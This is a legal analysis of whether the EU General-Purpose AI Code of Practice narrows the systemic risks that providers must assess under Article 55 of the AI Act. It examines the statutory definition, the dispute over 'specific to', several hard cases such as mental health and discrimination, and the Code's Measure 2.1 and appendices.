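# Whether the EU Code of Practice can limit the systemic risks that AI providers must assess

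## The AI Act, the Code of Practice and the question between them

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are finished applications such as recruitment software or chatbots. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. Article 55 places extra duties on providers of the most capable of these models. They must test their models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Most importantly for this report, they must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". A systemic risk is, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm across the EU that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

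Article 55 is short and contains no method for finding or measuring such a risk. The method is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document of 10 July 2025, and specifically in its Safety and Security Chapter. Every company that signs the chapter commits itself to assess four risks, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, call the specified systemic risks:

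- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, where a model helps someone to cause an attack or accident with such materials;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model helps attackers to mount large and sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, where a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

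Article 55 has no such list, so a provider that carefully assesses the four risks may have done all that the law requires or only part of it.

### Who carries the duties and who supervises them

The Article 55 duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or other body that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. They apply if the model has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, or if the Commission designates the model as equivalent. Unless its provider shows otherwise, a model counts as having high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. Publishing a model's weights does not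 exempt its provider from Article 55. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the full Act, shows that the EU's July 2026 amendments left Articles 51, 52 and 55, which contain these rules, unchanged.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these providers through its AI Office. The Office has no legal personality of its own. Under Article 3(47), every reference to the AI Office in the Act is a reference to the Commission, so when the Office demands a document or fines a company, it legally acts as the Commission. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but not the models themselves.

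The AI Board, a body of member state representatives, advises the Commission on whether a code covers the Act's obligations. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion but makes the decision itself.

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including the providers it was meant to guide. Nine of the experts put their names to the Safety and Security Chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The Commission appointed them, but they had no power to make law and did not claim any. They describe the chapter as specifying "a way of complying" with one subset of the Act's obligations, in a statement on a website about the Act run by the Future of Life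 Institute, a non-profit organisation.

These experts are a separate group from the Scientific Panel, which has 60 members, advises the AI Office and national authorities on enforcement, and can alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over what the Act means. A provider can challenge a Commission fine there, and the judges can interpret Article 55 differently from the Commission and the Code's drafters.

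### The instruments, from the strongest to the weakest

Six kinds of document bear on a provider's position. In descending order of legal force they are:

1. A regulation, such as the AI Act, is a law of the European Parliament and the Council that binds directly in every member state.
2. An implementing act is a binding Commission measure that sets uniform conditions for applying a law and may not change its essential content.
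3. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request; using it is optional, but whoever follows it has a presumption of conformity, so that the law takes them to comply with the duties it covers unless someone shows the contrary.
4. Commission guidelines explain how the Commission reads a law and intends to apply it, and bind neither providers nor courts.
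5. A Commission opinion records a view or a finding and has no binding force under the EU treaties; the Commission's finding that the Code is adequate took this form.
6. A code of practice is a voluntary text, on which a provider may rely to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until a harmonised standard appears.

Only the first two bind providers. The order of the rest is only approximate, because Article 55(2) names standards and codes and attaches a consequence to each, but does not mention guidelines or opinions. The Code thus has a role under that article that the Commission's guidelines lack, even though its drafters had no authority to interpret the Act.

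The AI Act ranks above the Code of Practice, and a voluntary text cannot by itself limit a regulation. But a higher law can give a lower instrument as much or as little effect as its makers choose, and Parliament and Council gave codes a role in Article 55(2). Whether the Code can limit the systemic risks that providers must assess therefore depends on how much effect that provision gives it.

Until July 2026, the Commission could have raised the Code's legal status by approving it through an implementing act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, removed that power. Its recitals give as a reason that codes of practice have "limited legal effect", which hints at how the legislators see the Code.

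### Dates and signatures

The Article 55 duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). For models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025, the rules apply only from 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act. A company can therefore have one model under full supervision and an older one to which the rules do not yet apply.

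According to the law firm Cooley, the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before enforcement began. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, in some cases to August 2028, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

Providers signed the Code around the time the duties began to apply, and others can still join because there is no deadline. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the official page on the Code, listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the European developers Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025) reported on 31 July 2025. xAI must prove its compliance on transparency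 and copyright by other means, but for the purposes of Article 55 it is in the same position as OpenAI and Google.

Meta declined to sign the Code, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). In September 2026, the Commission's list of signatories still did not include Meta or the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Any of these companies that provides a model with systemic risk in the EU must meet the Article 55 duties even without signing, and has to satisfy the Commission through what the Act calls alternative adequate means.

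A company can be among the 21 signatories without having Article 55 duties. Under Article 56(7), a provider without a systemic-risk model may adhere only to the parts of a code that concern all general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that such a provider may also choose to commit to the Safety and Security Chapter. Several of the smaller signatories may well have no model near the threshold.

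### A signatory that never looks at mental health

Suppose a signatory of the Safety and Security Chapter trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and releases it in the EU in the autumn of 2026, mainly through a chatbot that tens of millions of people use every day. Its staff test the model thoroughly for the four specified systemic risks, bring in outside evaluators, reduce the risks they find and send the AI Office the documents that the Code calls for. But nobody at the company ever raises the possibility that the model could harm public mental health on a large scale, for instance by deepening isolation, dependence or delusions in people who talk to it for hours a day.

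In this example, any harm would come about without manipulation. The model agrees with its users and keeps them company, and nobody uses it to steer what a population believes or does, so the company cannot reply that its work on harmful manipulation already covered this harm. Nobody yet knows whether the harm is real, and the complaint against the company is that it did not try to find out.

Whether large-scale harm to mental health meets the Act's definition of a systemic risk needs a separate argument. The company may also not have kept to the Code, which commits signatories to a process for identifying risks beyond the four. The example matters because a company could easily end up in this position in good faith, having documented many evaluations and believing that it only had to assess those four risks.

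The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) refers to risks of large-scale harm "such as" the four and lists threats to fundamental rights alongside them. This news item has no legal force and does not mention mental health, but its wording suggests that the Commission does not consider the list of four closed.

### Duty, proof and enforcement

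People discussing the benefits of signing tend to mention legal certainty. The European Commission promised signatories more of it in July 2025, and Reuters reported that companies that don't sign will go without it. Bertuzzi reported more concrete benefits, saying signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company could have one of these advantages without the others, so asking whether the Code protects the signatory in the example means asking three questions.

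The first question is whether the Code changes the duty. If signing reduces what Article 55 requires to the four specified systemic risks, the company omitted nothing and there is no breach. If the duty stays as wide as the Act's definition, the company may have broken the law on the day it released the model, even if its work on the four risks was good. This question is about the meaning of the Act, on which the Court of Justice would have the final say.

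A separate question is whether the Code changes how a provider proves its compliance. Suppose the duty did extend to mental health. The provider might still argue that its Code documents are evidence that it met Article 55 as a whole, and that the Commission has to show otherwise. Or the documents might count only for the subjects they cover, which would leave the provider with no evidence on mental health. The answer depends largely on the difference between relying on a code and having a presumption of conformity.

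The AI Office is small for its task and has to choose what to investigate. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Borak, in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026), expected the Office to begin with priority issues, such as safety and security, that are widespread among all providers. A signatory that has done strong work on the four specified risks may therefore be a low priority. But the Office can revise its priorities without any change in the law, and it now runs a channel through which a whistleblower at the company could report that nobody examined a risk outside those four.

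## What the Act itself requires providers to assess

Even without a Code, a provider would have to work out which risks Article 55 requires it to assess. It would start with the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), because the duty covers every risk that meets that definition and no others. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows no change to the definition in July 2026, so the wording that Parliament and Council adopted in 2024 still applies.

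### The definition of systemic risk

Article 3(65) builds on the word "risk", which Article 3(2) defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which Article 3(64) defines by comparison with the most advanced models.
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market". This impact has to come either from the models' reach or from negative effects, actual or "reasonably foreseeable", on at least one of five interests: fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety, and society as a whole.
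- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer of a model through the companies that build products on it to the people who use them.

A risk must meet all of these conditions to be systemic under the Act, so even a grave risk that fails one of them does not qualify. Only the market condition can be met in more than one way. The impact on the market can come from either reach or negative effects, and those effects can be actual or foreseeable and need to harm only one of the five interests. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) divides the definition in much the same way and concludes that high-impact capabilities are necessary for systemic risk but not sufficient.

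The reach alternative can cover risks that the other alternative does not. If thousands of European firms ran their invoicing on one model and a fault stopped them all on the same day, the loss would be commercial and might not affect health, security or rights, but the model's reach could still make the impact on the market significant.

The reference to the market is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it requires an effect on trade, and a mass violation of people's dignity might affect trade very little. Hacker and colleagues connect this economic reading with the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to support the internal market. They prefer to treat the Union market as a legal construct that incorporates fundamental rights, citing Article 1(1), which makes protecting those rights an aim of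 the Act. They admit that the wording does not settle the matter, since a market impact must still be shown. Their best evidence is the phrase "due to", which makes harm to health or rights a cause of market impact. If the test were purely commercial, there would have been little point in listing fundamental rights.

The five interests do not include the environment, although Article 1(1) lists environmental protection among the Act's aims. A provider would therefore have to assess its models' electricity use as a systemic risk only if the resulting harm extended to one of the five interests, such as public health or society as a whole, and the risk also met the other conditions.

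The words "can be" mean that a risk only has to be capable of propagating. Hacker and colleagues describe this propagation as vertical, from a model into the services built on it, in contrast to the spread of content among a platform's users. Article 3(68) counts a company that builds a product on its own model as a downstream provider, so a company that offers its model mainly through its own chatbot would find it hard to argue that it has no value chain.

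### The duty in Article 55(1)

Two of the four points in Article 55(1) concern risk assessment. Point (a) requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods. The evaluation must include adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model do harm) "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". Point (b) requires providers to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level", including their sources, whether the risks come from a model's development, release or use.

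The word "possible" matters where the science is unsettled. A provider can't wait for researchers to prove that a danger is real, because finding out is part of the duty. The word "identifying" in point (a) supports this, because the tests are meant to find risks as well as measure those the provider already has in mind.

The sources of a risk are the conditions that produce it or make it worse. Recital 110 lists many, including misuse, unreliability, unfairness, weak security, autonomy, access to tools and the chance that someone removes a model's guardrails. A provider assessing cyber offence should therefore also assess how easily an attacker could remove the model's guardrails.

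The reference to development fits awkwardly with Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of a model before its release. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission nevertheless treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run, the main training on a huge body of data, and expects providers to assess systemic risk continuously from then on. The provisions are compatible if the duty falls on whoever releases a model and covers risks that arose before release. It is less clear whether the duty covers a model that the company never releases.

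The Act does not define "at Union level". The phrase presumably excludes harm confined to one workplace or village, but it need not require harm in every member state, since recital 110 includes chain reactions that affect "an entire city".

Article 55(1)(b) doesn't contain the word "all", so a provider might argue that it complies once it has assessed some systemic risks. It could cite Article 34(1) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, which obliges very large platforms to assess "any" systemic risks from their services. Parliament and Council did not copy that word into Article 55(1)(b) when they adopted the AI Act two years later.

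That argument is weak. If a provider could choose which systemic risks to assess, it could choose the easiest, and the duty would mean very little. The legislators also limited the duties in the neighbouring points explicitly, where providers must report "relevant" information about serious incidents and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The only such adjective in point (b) is "possible", which widens the duty. The Digital Services Act lists four categories that every platform must examine, while the AI Act has only a general definition, so nothing in Article 55 makes some systemic risks compulsory and others optional.

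The text therefore supports a duty to assess every systemic risk that a competent provider could reasonably foresee. That duty can hardly cover dangers that nobody could have foreseen. Providers need not put the same effort into every risk, and under the European Commission's guidelines, measures should be proportionate to the risks. A provider might spend months assessing the risk of biological weapons and dismiss a remote danger in two pages, provided it gives reasons.

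Good safeguards don't excuse a provider from assessing a risk either, at least in the Commission's view. Hacker and colleagues suggest that a model with near-perfect guardrails might not present systemic risk at all. In its guidelines, the Commission rejects this argument when a provider uses it to contest its model's classification. Mitigations count towards the duty to mitigate, but the model "still poses systemic risks". The same reasoning should apply to each risk separately, so that a provider has to assess the risk before taking its safeguards into account.

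### Recital 110 and the weight of a recital

Recitals are the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law. Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks that go well beyond the Code's four. They include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health, damage to democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The recital adds dangers that "international approaches" had identified by 2024. These include weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of control, but also models that copy themselves, interference with critical infrastructure, harmful bias, disinformation and harm to privacy. The list is expressly not exhaustive.

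While the Code was still in draft, researchers read the Act broadly. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) gave its participants four categories based on the risks that the Act mentions: disruption of critical sectors, negative effects on democratic processes, serious risks to public health and safety (including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones), and harmful bias and discrimination. Unlike the paper, the Code has a separate category for loss of control and none for discrimination, which suggests that its four risks are only one possible selection from the recital.

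A recital has no binding force. The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that nobody can rely on a law's preamble to depart from its provisions. Courts use recitals to choose between meanings that the words of an article allow. Recital 110 therefore cannot make discrimination a systemic risk if discrimination is not specific to high-impact capabilities. But if "specific to" can have two meanings, and one of them would exclude most of the recital's examples, that is a good reason to prefer the other.

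### The dispute over "specific to"

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* hold the narrow reading. In a statement accompanying the text, they call specificity to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They also ask the Commission to declare that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities", where the frontier is the most capable models that exist at a given time. On this view, a danger that ordinary models already pose is not systemic just because a frontier model poses it too.

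The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of "specific to", since something specific to a group belongs to that group and not to others. Article 3(64) ties the group to the level of the most advanced models. Legislators could have written "increased by" if they had wanted to include risks that advanced capabilities merely aggravate. Recital 111 also supports the narrow reading because it states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", although it also allows a model to be classified on the alternative ground of wide reach. The Commission's guidelines paraphrase the definition as covering risks specific to the most advanced models.

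The chairs were mainly worried about how many companies the rules would cover, which limits what their statement proves. They had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. Most of their proposals concern which models the rules cover: a new threshold, a quick way for providers to contest their classification, and criteria other than computing power. They do not discuss whether, for instance, discrimination by a frontier model counts as a systemic risk.

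The Commission seems to have taken up concerns about the compute threshold first. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that a review of the threshold was a priority for the year, but work on systemic-risk criteria was not. It cited an internal note that the news service MLex had seen.

On the wide reading, a risk that weaker models also pose is systemic if advanced capabilities make it significantly worse. The best argument for this reading comes from Article 3(2), which defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Risk is then a quantity, and the question is whether its size depends on advanced capabilities. For example, an old model and a new one may both help somebody make a poison, but if success is ten times as likely with the new one, a risk of that size exists only because of the new model's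 capabilities. Recital 110 fits this reading well, since it describes systemic risks as increasing "with model capabilities and model reach", and a risk can only increase if some of it already existed.

Hacker and colleagues reach the wide reading after considering two more extreme ones. Under the strictest, a category of risk would count only if less capable models did not pose it at all. That would exclude cyberattacks and bioterrorism, because older models can assist with both. Under the loosest, a capability would count if the most advanced models had it, even if all other models had it too. Writing text would then qualify, and so would discrimination and hallucination (the confident production of false statements). They would like the law to be this open but conclude that it is not, which makes their conclusion somewhat more credible. Their reason is that Article 51 links high-impact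 capabilities to benchmarks and computing power, which makes sense only if the Act means advanced abilities and not the mere ability to write.

The chairs cannot hold the strictest version either, since their own chapter treats cyber offence and weapons as systemic risks. So both camps can accept that a weaker model shows traces of a systemic risk. They disagree about whether to include a danger that is already serious with ordinary models and that a frontier model makes worse. Only the wide reading includes it.

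The wide reading fits the Act as a whole better because it gives effect to the definition of risk and to more of recital 110. But nobody has settled which baseline to compare a new model with (last year's best model, an average model or a search engine), or how large an increase is "significant". If each model only has to be compared with its predecessor, ten small increases could add up to a great danger without any one of them counting as significant.

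A worse problem with the narrow reading is that a danger could stop being systemic even though just as many people could suffer from it. The Commission does not regard high-impact capabilities as a fixed level, so the level rises as models improve. Dangers that only frontier models pose today would no longer be systemic once cheaper models catch up. Hacker and colleagues object that the Act makes a conceptual mistake, because less advanced models can also cause large-scale harm. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, similarly observes that a model below the frontier may still help with cyberattacks. These are reasons to amend Article 3(65), but a court has to apply it as written.

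### Five hard cases

**Help with biological weapons** qualifies as a systemic risk on either reading. A weak model may repeat what is in a textbook, but people fear that an advanced one could guide someone with little training through the difficult steps. Recital 110 also mentions lower barriers to weapons development. It is less clear which models the Act covers. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model for designing proteins, meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk. But under the Commission's indicative test, a general-purpose model can generate language, or images or video from text, so a specialised biological model may well fall outside Article 55, however dangerous it is.

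The recital and the definition differ most on **discriminatory output at scale**. Recital 110 mentions discrimination twice, and a biased model that many employers and banks use could distort hiring and lending across the EU, which would count as market impact even in a commercial sense. But older models are biased too, so the narrow reading excludes this risk, and the wide reading includes it only if greater capability makes the discrimination significantly worse. That might happen if companies let advanced models make decisions they would never have given to weaker ones. If advanced models are about as biased as weaker ones, or less biased, the risk is not systemic on Hacker and colleagues' account, even if it is high in absolute terms.

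**Sexual abuse imagery** fits the definition of systemic risk even less well. Hacker and colleagues give "nudification", the creation of fake nude pictures of real people, as an example of severe harm from image models that are not at the frontier. A frontier model might produce more convincing pictures, but simple tools already cause much of the harm. The scandal over such images from Grok on the platform X owed much to distribution. Wide reach helps a risk meet the market condition but doesn't make it specific to a capability. The legislators dealt with the problem in Article 5 instead, where two new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company can violate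 them by releasing a system that foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards, whether or not the underlying model is advanced.

In the **mental health** case, the signatory never looked for harm. Public health is one of the five interests, and the chatbot has tens of millions of users, so a large effect is conceivable. The AI Act is less explicit here than the Digital Services Act, which covers serious harm to mental well-being and, in its recitals, behavioural addiction. On the narrow reading, the company can argue that the danger isn't specific to frontier models, because people grew attached to far simpler chatbots decades ago. On the wide reading, the answer depends on whether the model's advanced capabilities, such as holding a coherent and personal conversation for months, make dependence or delusion more likely or more severe. A tendency to flatter users would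 not be enough by itself, because it isn't a capability. The company doesn't know whether its model's capabilities have this effect, but Article 55 covers "possible" systemic risks, so it should at least have investigated.

**Concentration of power**, the possibility that a small group could use AI to take control of a state or an economy, appears in neither the definition nor recital 110. But the risk easily meets the condition of being specific to high-impact capabilities, since the group would need models good enough to replace the many soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation it would otherwise have to win. Such a takeover would also harm society as a whole and fundamental rights. The other conditions are harder to meet. A provider might dispute that the harm is reasonably foreseeable, and if the group is the provider's own management, using a model inside the company, it is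 hard to see how anything would spread across the value chain. Ordinary market dominance by a few AI companies is a separate issue that has more to do with their commercial position than with what any model can do.

Some of the narrowing attributed to the Code may therefore already be in the Act. A provider that left out nudification could defend itself with Article 3(65) alone, whether or not it had signed the Code. But it would need a reason why each risk it left out fails the definition. Saying that a risk is not one of the four would not be enough, because even the narrow reading selects risks by their connection with advanced capabilities and sets no fixed number.

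## What the Code commits its signatories to assess

The Code gives signatories a procedure for deciding which risks meet the definition in Article 3(65). The European Commission's published Safety and Security Chapter has ten broad commitments, each with more detailed measures. Signatories promise in Commitment 2 to identify the systemic risks stemming from their model, and Measure 2.1 sets out how.

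### How Measure 2.1 works

Measure 2.1 combines an open process with a fixed list. The open process has three steps:

1. The signatory compiles a list of risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic". It works from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which match the five interests in Article 3(65). It has to take account of research and other general information, of what it knows about its own and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses, and of anything relevant that bodies such as the AI Office communicate to it.
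2. It analyses the nature and sources of the risks on the list, using Appendices 1.2 and 1.3.
3. On the basis of that analysis, it identifies which of them are systemic risks stemming from the model.

The signatory then adds the four specified systemic risks from Appendix 1.4, whatever the open process produced.

Appendix 1.1 gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile the list. They include major accidents, critical infrastructure, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power and sexual abuse imagery. A signatory doesn't have to list every example, but it can hardly draw upon one that it hasn't considered. Some of the examples, such as concentration of power and non-human welfare, go beyond the Act's own lists. That doesn't widen the definition of systemic risk, because the list contains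 only candidates at this stage.

Appendix 1.2 returns to the Act's definition by separating "essential" characteristics of systemic risk from "contributing" ones. The essential characteristics are the three conditions of Article 3(65). A risk has a contributing characteristic if it grows with a model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, materialises quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or allows a few actors to do disproportionate harm. The appendix doesn't explain how to weigh these, but the labels suggest that a risk must have all three essential characteristics to be systemic, however many contributing ones it has.

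Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk. Fourteen are capabilities, such as long-term planning or persuading people. Ten are propensities, or ways a model tends to behave, such as producing false statements or showing discriminatory bias. The other 13 concern a model's circumstances, including its access to tools, its number of users and the vulnerability of the social environment it affects. The list is not exhaustive, so a signatory can't reject a risk merely because its source is not listed.

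Appendix 1.4 defines the four specified systemic risks and gives some ways each could arise. For example, loss of control could come from models that autonomously create or improve other AI, and harmful manipulation could work through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting".

These appendices give some support to both sides in the dispute over "specific to". The drafters made specificity an essential characteristic and listed growth with capabilities separately, as a contributing one. This favours the narrow reading, because they would hardly have needed the separate entry if growth alone made a risk specific to advanced capabilities. But their definitions of weapons risk and cyber offence include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, and their definition of manipulation includes a significant increase in the ability to persuade. These dangers existed already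 and a better model makes them worse, so they fit the wide reading of systemic risk. The Code doesn't resolve the dispute, so each signatory has to take a position when applying Appendix 1.2.

A signatory must identify all four risks, even if it believes its model doesn't pose one of them. It can then show in its analysis that the risk is low. This may demand more than Article 55 does. If harmful manipulation by a particular model failed one of the conditions in Article 3(65), the Act would not require the provider to assess it, but a signatory would still have committed to doing so.

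### Whether the Code limits assessment to four risks

Measure 2.1 commits signatories to identify the systemic risks they find through the open process as well as the specified ones. This contradicts the common summary of the Code, that signatories have to assess only four risks.

Lawyers consider more than the wording, though. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the Code, on who at a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It uses the usual methods for EU legislation: the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose, together with general principles such as proportionality and *effet utile* (a provision should have a useful effect). These methods work equally well for Measure 2.1.

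The context is strong evidence that the systemic risks to be assessed are not limited to the four specified ones. If they were, the three-step process and most of Appendices 1.1 to 1.3 would have no use. For example, a signatory does not need to consider discriminatory bias as a source of risk in order to assess chemical weapons. Measure 4.1 also has a special rule for cases where "the systemic risk is not a specified systemic risk", which would never apply. According to Appendix 1.4, the drafters derived the four from the same types, characteristics and sources that signatories use in the three-step process, taking international approaches into account. They therefore did part of the work in advance for all signatories, and they listed the results only for the purpose of the second point of Measure 2.1.

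In the chapter's recital on interpretation, signatories recognise that they should interpret all commitments and measures in light of the chapter's objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. If Appendix 1 is in doubt, they should interpret it "in good faith" in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. A signatory unsure whether Appendix 1.4 is a complete list would therefore have to consult the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which contains no list.

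The glossary also prevents a company from using the Code's wording to narrow the meaning of "systemic risk." Where the chapter uses a term that Article 3 of the Act defines, the Act's definition applies and "shall prevail" over any competing interpretation. Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk," so when signatories promise in Commitment 2 to identify the systemic risks stemming from their model, they are promising to identify every risk that meets this definition.

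The recital applies to Appendix 1 only in cases of doubt. In the same recital, signatories recognise that they should interpret the chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance, so the Office can influence how they understand their commitments. Another recital makes the depth of assessment proportionate to the risk. None of this makes the four risks a maximum. The objectives at the front of the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) also state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, which suggests that the Code was not meant to define the duty.

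The common summary is still right that the four risks are the only ones every signatory is certain to assess in depth. A company may go through the open process carefully, conclude that nothing else on its list is systemic, and end up with the same four risks as a company that skipped the process. An outsider who saw only the list of risks each company tested could not tell that only the first had followed Measure 2.1.

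### Where other systemic risks get weaker treatment

The signatory decides whether any risk beyond the four is systemic. Measure 2.1 sets no standard of proof for that decision and doesn't require outside experts to review it. Two companies with very similar models could complete all three steps and still reach opposite conclusions about discrimination if one read "specific to" narrowly and the other read it broadly.

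Most of the demanding work in the chapter applies only to risks that a signatory has identified as systemic. For each of those, it has to develop scenarios of how the risk might materialise, test the model, work out the pathways to harm, and estimate the probability and severity of that harm. If it rejects a risk at the third step, it has to do none of this. But a signatory often can't tell whether a risk depends on advanced capabilities until it has tested the model, so it might reject a risk for lack of evidence and never run the tests that could provide that evidence.

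A signatory that reads its commitments in good faith should avoid this trap. The glossary describes model evaluation as a technique for every stage of systemic risk assessment, including identification. The signatories also recognise the importance of the precautionary principle for systemic risks where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. These passages support running at least a small test before rejecting a plausible risk, although Measure 2.1 doesn't expressly require one.

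Measure 4.1, which covers how a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, is the only place where the chapter explicitly sets a different standard for other systemic risks. For each specified systemic risk, the signatory must define tiers, which are measurable levels based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. A tier for cyber offence might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. For other systemic risks, the signatory may choose different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

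Under Measure 1.1, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk across its models. The Framework has to describe which safeguards each tier would require and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. A signatory that uses the exception has no tiers for the risk, so it does not have to make these plans or forecasts and can deal with the risk one model at a time.

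There are still good reasons for the exception. Dependence on a chatbot, for instance, may have more to do with how long people use it than with any capability a laboratory can measure, and a badly chosen tier could give false reassurance. A signatory that uses other criteria must describe and justify them, and explain how they ensure that the risk is acceptable. The standard is looser, but a company that sets such criteria is at least assessing the risk.

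The AI Office learns about these decisions mainly from the Model Report, which a signatory normally submits by the time it releases a model. Measure 7.3 requires the report to describe how the signatory looked for risks of the five types. The report must also describe the systemic risks stemming from the model and justify that description. But the measure doesn't explicitly require the signatory to list the risks it considered and rejected, or to explain each rejection, so a company that preferred to say little could describe its method in general terms and omit both. The AI Office could argue that it needs the list and the explanations, since the report must contain "any information relevant to understanding" the results.

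Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers make many judgements of this kind, such as what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is a little too strong for signatories, who undertake in Measure 10.1 to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. Rejecting mass discrimination as a systemic risk would surely be a key decision. Martino Lena's concern is still justified in practice, because the Office has to request this information and has little reason to do so for a risk that the report never mentions.

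Appendix 2 lets a signatory do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The signatory makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. The earlier model must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, and the signatory must have no reasonable grounds to believe that the earlier model's risks are unacceptable. The signatory doesn't need an independent external evaluation of a risk if the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and the signatory foresees no materially different scenarios or material increase in that risk.

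These rules are formally the same for all systemic risks, but they may work differently for the ones that companies have studied least. Several large developers had been testing whether their models could help with biological weapons well before July 2025, so they have some evidence about that risk in their older models. By contrast, an older model might pass as a safe reference for mental health risks simply because nobody tested it for them. However, the comparison requires benchmarks for the particular risk, so a signatory without them cannot use the exemption. Even with the exemption in Appendix 2, a signatory must identify the risks its new model poses before it makes the comparison.

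A signatory can skip the six-monthly update of its Model Report if the model is similarly safe for each systemic risk the signatory has identified. This leaves a gap, because the signatory can use this exemption even if it has failed to identify other risks.

Appendix 3, on the quality of model evaluations, also applies equally to the four risks and the rest. Once a signatory has identified a risk as systemic, its tests must be scientifically rigorous, the testers must have relevant expertise, and independent evaluators must normally test the model as well. The appendix describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Some of these requirements fit misuse better than other harms. For example, testers must match the skills of the people who might misuse the model, but there may be no such people if a chatbot slowly makes its users dependent on it. Signatories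 must also test the model under the conditions in which people will use it, a requirement that fits that case much better.

Qualified outside evaluators may also be hard to find for a subject few people have studied. If a signatory searches early, for instance through a public call, and still finds none, it may proceed without them as long as it accounts for the extra uncertainty. This exception is likely to matter more for a new kind of risk than for cyber offence, where an industry of testers already exists.

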